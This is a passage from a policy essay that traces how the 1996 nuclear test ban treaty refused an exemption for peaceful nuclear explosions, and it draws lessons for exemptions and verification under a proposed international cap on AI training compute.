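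Political scientists have studied treaty flexibility more systematically, though mostly in trade. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner used a mathematical model in 2001 to argue that escape clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments cannot foresee pressure at home. In their model, the clause works only if governments face a penalty for using it. Without a penalty they use it all the time, and if the penalty is too high they break the agreement instead.

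In 2008 Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested whether flexibility helps cooperation. One of the world trade system's escape routes lets countries put extra duties on unfairly cheap imports. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries whose laws allowed these duties were more likely to join the system and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of more than 200 treaties on many subjects, which avoids picking only famous cases. She found that negotiators tend to match flexible terms to the uncertainties they face. But her evidence comes mainly from the treaties' terms, so it shows less about whether governments later abused the flexible ones.

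The idea that an exemption should place a burden on the government using it fits the three treaties fairly well. Under the whaling convention, Japan could issue a permit with little consequence beyond having to file a report and face some criticism. A government that wanted a methyl bromide exemption had to apply again every year and provide evidence that no alternative would do. But an escape clause in a trade agreement gives temporary relief from a rule. A government can lower a tariff again when the pressure passes, whereas it cannot recall an AI model that has been copied.

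## Refusing an exemption: why the 1996 test ban covers peaceful explosions

The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has no exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, so governments have none to misuse. Negotiators considered several, including one that would have required four-fifths of the treaty's members to approve each explosion, and rejected them all. China, the only government that openly insisted on an exemption, instead got a clause describing how members might someday lift the ban on peaceful explosions.

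### The Soviet moratorium offer of 1977–1980

The Soviet Union had faced the same choice 20 years earlier. In 1975 it submitted a draft of a complete test ban to the United Nations. Britain and the United States criticised it, partly for its treatment of peaceful explosions, and the three governments began talks in Geneva on 3 October 1977. Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban, that they disagreed at first about how intrusive inspections should be and whether the treaty should wait for France and China to join. They also disagreed about peaceful explosions, which the Soviet side wanted to keep legal.

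Within a year Soviet negotiators had agreed to a moratorium on peaceful explosions, though not to a permanent ban. This was a real concession, since the Soviet programme was active while the American one, Plowshare, had just ended. But a moratorium would have let the Soviet laboratories keep their engineers and designs ready for a restart.

The talks failed for other reasons. American weapons laboratories and military leaders opposed a complete ban, and President Carter tried to win them over by shortening the proposed treaty to five years and then to three. He also accepted tests with a yield of up to 100 pounds of TNT. After Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, the United States asked to suspend the talks and formally withdrew in 1982. The moratorium on peaceful explosions never took effect, and Soviet engineers continued to carry them out until 1988.

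The Soviet government, which had the largest civil programme, was therefore willing to suspend it in return for a ban on weapon tests. This may have been a small concession, though. If the moratorium had lasted only as long as Carter's final version of the treaty, the programme would have stopped for three years.

### China's case for keeping the option

The next serious negotiations began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that then had 38 member governments. It decides by consensus, so China could block a treaty it disliked. In March 1995, Australia proposed a text that banned weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", much as the 1963 treaty had, and most members came to support it. China's text, like the Soviet draft of 1963, banned only weapon tests, so a government could have set off a nuclear explosion and still complied by calling it peaceful.

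China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, defended this position on 28 March 1996. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), Sha argued that arms control should not hold back peaceful science and technology. He said China had a huge population and little energy or mineral wealth per person, so it could not "abandon forever" a technology that might suit its needs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Tlatelolco both provided for peaceful explosions. Sha shared the worry that governments might misuse them, but thought a strict approval procedure and international monitoring of each project from start to finish would address this risk.

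*China's Big Bang Theory*, a mocking Los Angeles Times editorial from April 1996, lists some of the uses China had in mind for peaceful nuclear explosions. Some were fairly ordinary, such as making craters to store water or oil, which resemble things Soviet engineers had built. Others included preventing changes in the climate and stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth.

China's strongest argument was against giving up the technology forever. The treaty was to have no expiry date, whereas the disappointing American and Soviet results came from a few decades of work with the devices of the time. A senior Chinese general acknowledged those results but told the negotiators that they did not justify banning the technology. Nobody could prove him wrong, because nobody knows what engineers will be able to do in a hundred years. Giving up peaceful explosions was also easier for the United States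 and Russia than for China, because they had already tried so many.

The legal precedents for an exemption were weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful explosions dated from a time when underground weapon tests were legal, and governments had never agreed on what the Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed.

Even if monitored, any civil explosion would give the country that conducted it an advantage once weapon tests were illegal. China stood to gain more from such explosions than the older nuclear powers. Acton (2025), in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It*, counts more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, 715 Russian ones and only 45 Chinese ones, and argues that new full-scale tests would therefore help Russia and particularly China to catch up. A civil explosion could help them in the same way.

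To calm fears that an exemption would help more countries build a bomb, China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could carry out peaceful explosions. This was hard to reconcile with its appeal to the needs of poor countries. India Environment Portal's *in focus 33* reported that Sha said he did not want peaceful explosions completely denied "to developing economies", but under China's proposal every developing country except China would have had to ask a nuclear power for help. Hardly any governments had asked for such help, although they had been able to since 1970.

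It is unclear how much China wanted the exemption for its own sake. Johnson writes that for the first two years most delegations saw it as a bargaining chip. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report that is friendly to Beijing, names two issues on which China held out late in the talks, neither of them peaceful explosions: the possible abuse of inspections, and which countries had to join before the treaty took effect. But by 1996 China had put so much effort and prestige into the demand that other delegations had begun to fear it might refuse to sign without something in return.

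### India, Russia and Iran offer alternatives

India responded to China's proposal with an amendment that would have extended the right to carry out peaceful explosions to any member that had already conducted one. In practice, this meant India, because of its 1974 test. Johnson thinks India hoped to be treated as a nuclear power and wanted to cause trouble for China, but did not expect to succeed. Pakistan, though close to China, opposed any exemption that India might use.

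In February 1996 China got some unexpected support from Russian diplomats. They circulated an idea from the 1977–1980 talks for a moratorium on peaceful explosions that would last until somebody found a way to carry them out without any military benefit. Russia never formally proposed it.

Iran went further and put a clause into a complete draft treaty, presented on 22 February. The clause would have let a government request a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if it demonstrated a real scientific or civil benefit. Four-fifths of the treaty's members would have had to approve, and inspectors would have checked that the purpose was peaceful. In a treaty with 150 members, a request would have needed 120 votes, so 31 governments could have blocked it.

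Several delegations that had opposed peaceful explosions liked Iran's idea because they expected that no request would ever get four-fifths of the votes. China would then have its clause without any explosion taking place.

### How a permission that nobody used could still do harm

Campaigners against nuclear testing realised that the clause could help weapons laboratories even if no request ever succeeded. To make a request, a government would have to show that its explosion would be useful and, under the Russian version, that it would bring no military benefit. The obvious people to do that research were the laboratories' weapons designers. Although the clause was meant to be useless, it could therefore have given the laboratories a reason to keep design teams together, and a government could have cited the treaty to defend their budgets.

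The campaigners also saw a problem with who could apply. If every member had the right to develop a peaceful device, countries that had renounced nuclear explosives under the Non-Proliferation Treaty could start designing them. If only the nuclear-weapon states had that right, the new treaty would confirm their privileges. Iranian diplomats gave ambiguous answers when asked which they intended.

According to Johnson, these arguments persuaded Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico, among others, to oppose both the Iranian and the Russian ideas. Johnson had coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign until 1992 and was reporting on the talks for four British organisations, so she may give campaigners too much credit. But the conference records confirm that opposition was broad by the end of March.

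At the meeting where Sha made his case, Austria objected to peaceful explosions because of their effects on health and the environment. It also warned of endless disputes over whether a given explosion was really peaceful. The Czech Republic called them useless and, above all, not credible. Brazil, which had claimed a right to such explosions until 1990, now supported a ban "without exceptions or conditions".

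Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, suggested a way for China to drop its demand for an exemption. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions without mentioning peaceful ones, and its members could amend it later if a good use for them was found. China would not be giving up the technology forever, and the laboratories would have no clause to cite. China was not yet ready to accept this.

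### From a temporary ban to Article VIII

China next offered the other four nuclear powers a deal. It would accept Australia's proposed ban in Article I if a separate Article II let the members permit peaceful explosions by consensus. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, left this provision out of the draft he presented on 28 May.

On 6 June Sha announced that China could accept "a temporary ban" if a later conference would reconsider it. Two days later China tested a nuclear weapon and said it would conduct one more test before September, then stop. The German foreign minister complained that the test devalued China's new flexibility, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996).

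At the same meeting, on 13 June, Canada objected even to mentioning peaceful explosions in the treaty. Its ambassador, Mark Moher, said a mention would give the idea fresh official recognition after 30 years of experience and might encourage more research. He suggested China could record its view in a formal statement instead. Japan urged China to accept the ban without conditions.

On 18 June, China proposed new wording under which review conferences would automatically consider peaceful explosions. Canada had just argued that the treaty should not contain such a clause, but it then agreed to help China rewrite it. Under their version, a conference would discuss peaceful explosions only if a member asked, and permitting them would require an amendment. The two governments also moved the clause from Article II, next to the ban, to Article VIII, which covers reviews of the treaty. Ramaker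 included it in his revised draft of 28 June.

| Proposal | Starting point | What would allow an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| China's original proposal | Legal for the five nuclear-weapon states | Approval and international monitoring |
| India's amendment | Legal for those five and, in practice, India | The same |
| Russia's idea | Moratorium | A way to rule out any military benefit |
| Iran's draft | Banned except in exceptional cases | Approval by four-fifths of members, with inspection |
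| China's separate Article II | Banned unless members agree | Consensus of members |
| Final text | Banned | Consensus at a review conference, then an amendment |

The June 1996 issue of *Disarmament Diplomacy* called the final clause a "face-saver". In July, the United States announced that it would support Ramaker's text unchanged. India rejected the treaty because it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect without India. The Geneva talks therefore ended on 9 August without unanimity (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty's supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which did not need unanimity and adopted it on 10 September. China signed on 24 September, immediately after the United States. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now describes the treaty as banning weapon tests and "all other nuclear explosions".

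#### What Article VIII requires

A government that wanted to dig a canal with nuclear explosives would have to go through these steps:

1. It waits for the first review conference, which takes place ten years after the treaty enters into force unless a majority of members decides otherwise.
2. It asks the conference to consider permitting underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The conference must then do so.
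3. The conference decides by consensus that such explosions may be permitted.
4. The conference works out an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits".
5. A separate conference of all the members adopts the amendment, again by consensus.

One government could stop the process at the third or fifth step, whereas under Iran's draft it would have taken 31 governments out of 150. Johnson notes that this process is harder than amending the treaty for any other reason, which requires consensus only once. At least on paper, China's clause therefore made peaceful explosions harder to legalise than if the treaty had not mentioned them.

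The fourth step may be impossible. According to the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the United States knows of no way to rule out military benefits from a peaceful explosion and does not foresee one. The word "any" covers even the little that designers learn from firing a proven device. If American officials keep to that view, the United States will presumably block every request.

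### A treaty still not in force

Nobody has been able to try this procedure, because the ten years have not begun. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed it. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. All four governments that suggested exemptions in 1996 are among the nine. China had insisted that the treaty not take effect until every country capable of a nuclear explosion had ratified it. If all nine ratified now, the first review conference would normally take place in about 2037.

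In the meantime the ban rests on voluntary moratoria, which look less secure than they did a few years ago. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapon tests to resume, although it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. American officials said in February 2026 that Russia and China had been testing secretly, which both deny. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that new tests could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

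The accusation against China concerns an event on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its weapon test site. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were far smaller than those from an explosion of 500 tons of TNT, the smallest it can confidently identify. Inspectors could in principle look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty's rules for on-site inspection do not apply until it enters into force.

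China has denied the accusation that it tested, rather than claiming that a test had a civil purpose. In 1974 India could admit its explosion and claim that it was peaceful, but a country that has signed the 1996 treaty cannot easily do that, even though the treaty is not yet in force.

### Which reasons apply to a training cap

The argument about research applies quite well to AI. A company hoping for an exemption from a training cap would want to keep people who knew how to plan very large runs, and it could cite the exemption clause to justify their salaries. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that also restricts research into better training methods. Exempt work could preserve skills that this agreement is supposed to let fade.

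Scientists looking for a nuclear explosive with no military benefit would mostly have learned about nuclear explosives, but researchers trying to prove that a large AI model is harmless might discover something that makes every model safer. A clause that encouraged this research could be useful even if no application for an exemption succeeded, provided the researchers could do most of it on models below the cap.

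The argument about military benefit applies to some training runs but not others. If developers had to rule out every dangerous use, no general-purpose model could be exempted. A weather model would nearly qualify, but a large DNA model probably would not, because further training might make it useful for designing viruses. A rule as strict as Article VIII would therefore exclude biology, the field with the best case for exceeding a low cap. Anyone who wants to allow such models has to accept some risk and specify how much.

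Low demand made it much easier to refuse an exemption in 1996. No government had a canal or gas project ready that needed a nuclear explosion, and the countries with experience of the technology had abandoned it. Austria's concern about fallout made the explosions even less attractive, and training runs have no equivalent of fallout. A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, would affect people who already have projects. It would have stopped the full version of Evo 2, whose developers could have named the patients who might benefit from a successor.

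A high enough cap could change this. None of the specialised models considered earlier is close to 10²⁷ FLOP, so governments that set the cap there could refuse all exemptions without restricting biologists for now. The situation would resemble 1996 until biology models reached the cap, perhaps around 2029. Companies that build general-purpose models would object much sooner, but the cap is meant to stop their training runs.

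Governments might also copy the 1996 compromise by banning every training run above the cap and promising to consider an amendment later. China's fear of giving up a technology forever is reasonable in AI too, since today's officials can't predict what larger models might do for medicine in 2040. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty also left peaceful explosions to a later amendment, which never came, so a hospital should treat such a promise as a refusal. Ten years is also a long wait in AI, and a rival government could veto a harmless model for reasons unrelated to safety.

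### Why zero is easier to check than a cap

A complete ban makes it simple to judge whether a large explosion broke the treaty, because analysts only need to establish that it was nuclear. Most Soviet peaceful explosions had yields of 2 to 20 kilotons, 4 to 40 times the level at which the monitoring network can confidently identify an explosion. If the treaty had allowed some of them, detecting a 10-kiloton explosion at a gas field would have led to disputes over its permit, its purpose and the device used.

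Until August 1995, the nuclear powers disagreed about how large an explosion the treaty should allow. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States counted explosions equivalent to four pounds of TNT as zero, which China would not accept. That left a much higher limit or a true zero, and France and the United States chose a true zero.

Governments still find it hard to check compliance with that limit at very low explosive yields. Acton explains that laboratories may lawfully compress nuclear material as long as they stop short of a chain reaction. An experiment that goes slightly further breaks the ban, but it may use identical equipment and release less energy than a fraction of an ounce of TNT. Disputes over such experiments matter for weapons research but not for peaceful explosions, because projects such as digging a canal need far larger blasts.

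A training cap without exemptions would be more like the old 150-kiloton limit than the 1996 ban. It would still permit smaller runs, so detecting training would not by itself prove a violation. Suppose a company declares a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the lowest proposed cap, and secretly continues to 1.1 × 10²⁴. On 1,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent of full speed, the declared run would take 26 days and the illegal one 32, so an inspector could not tell them apart for the first 26 days.

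Refusing exemptions would still spare inspectors the harder job of working out what a run above the cap was for. A power meter cannot show whether a run is training a cancer model or a chatbot, but inspectors would not need to know, because both would be illegal above the same number of FLOP.
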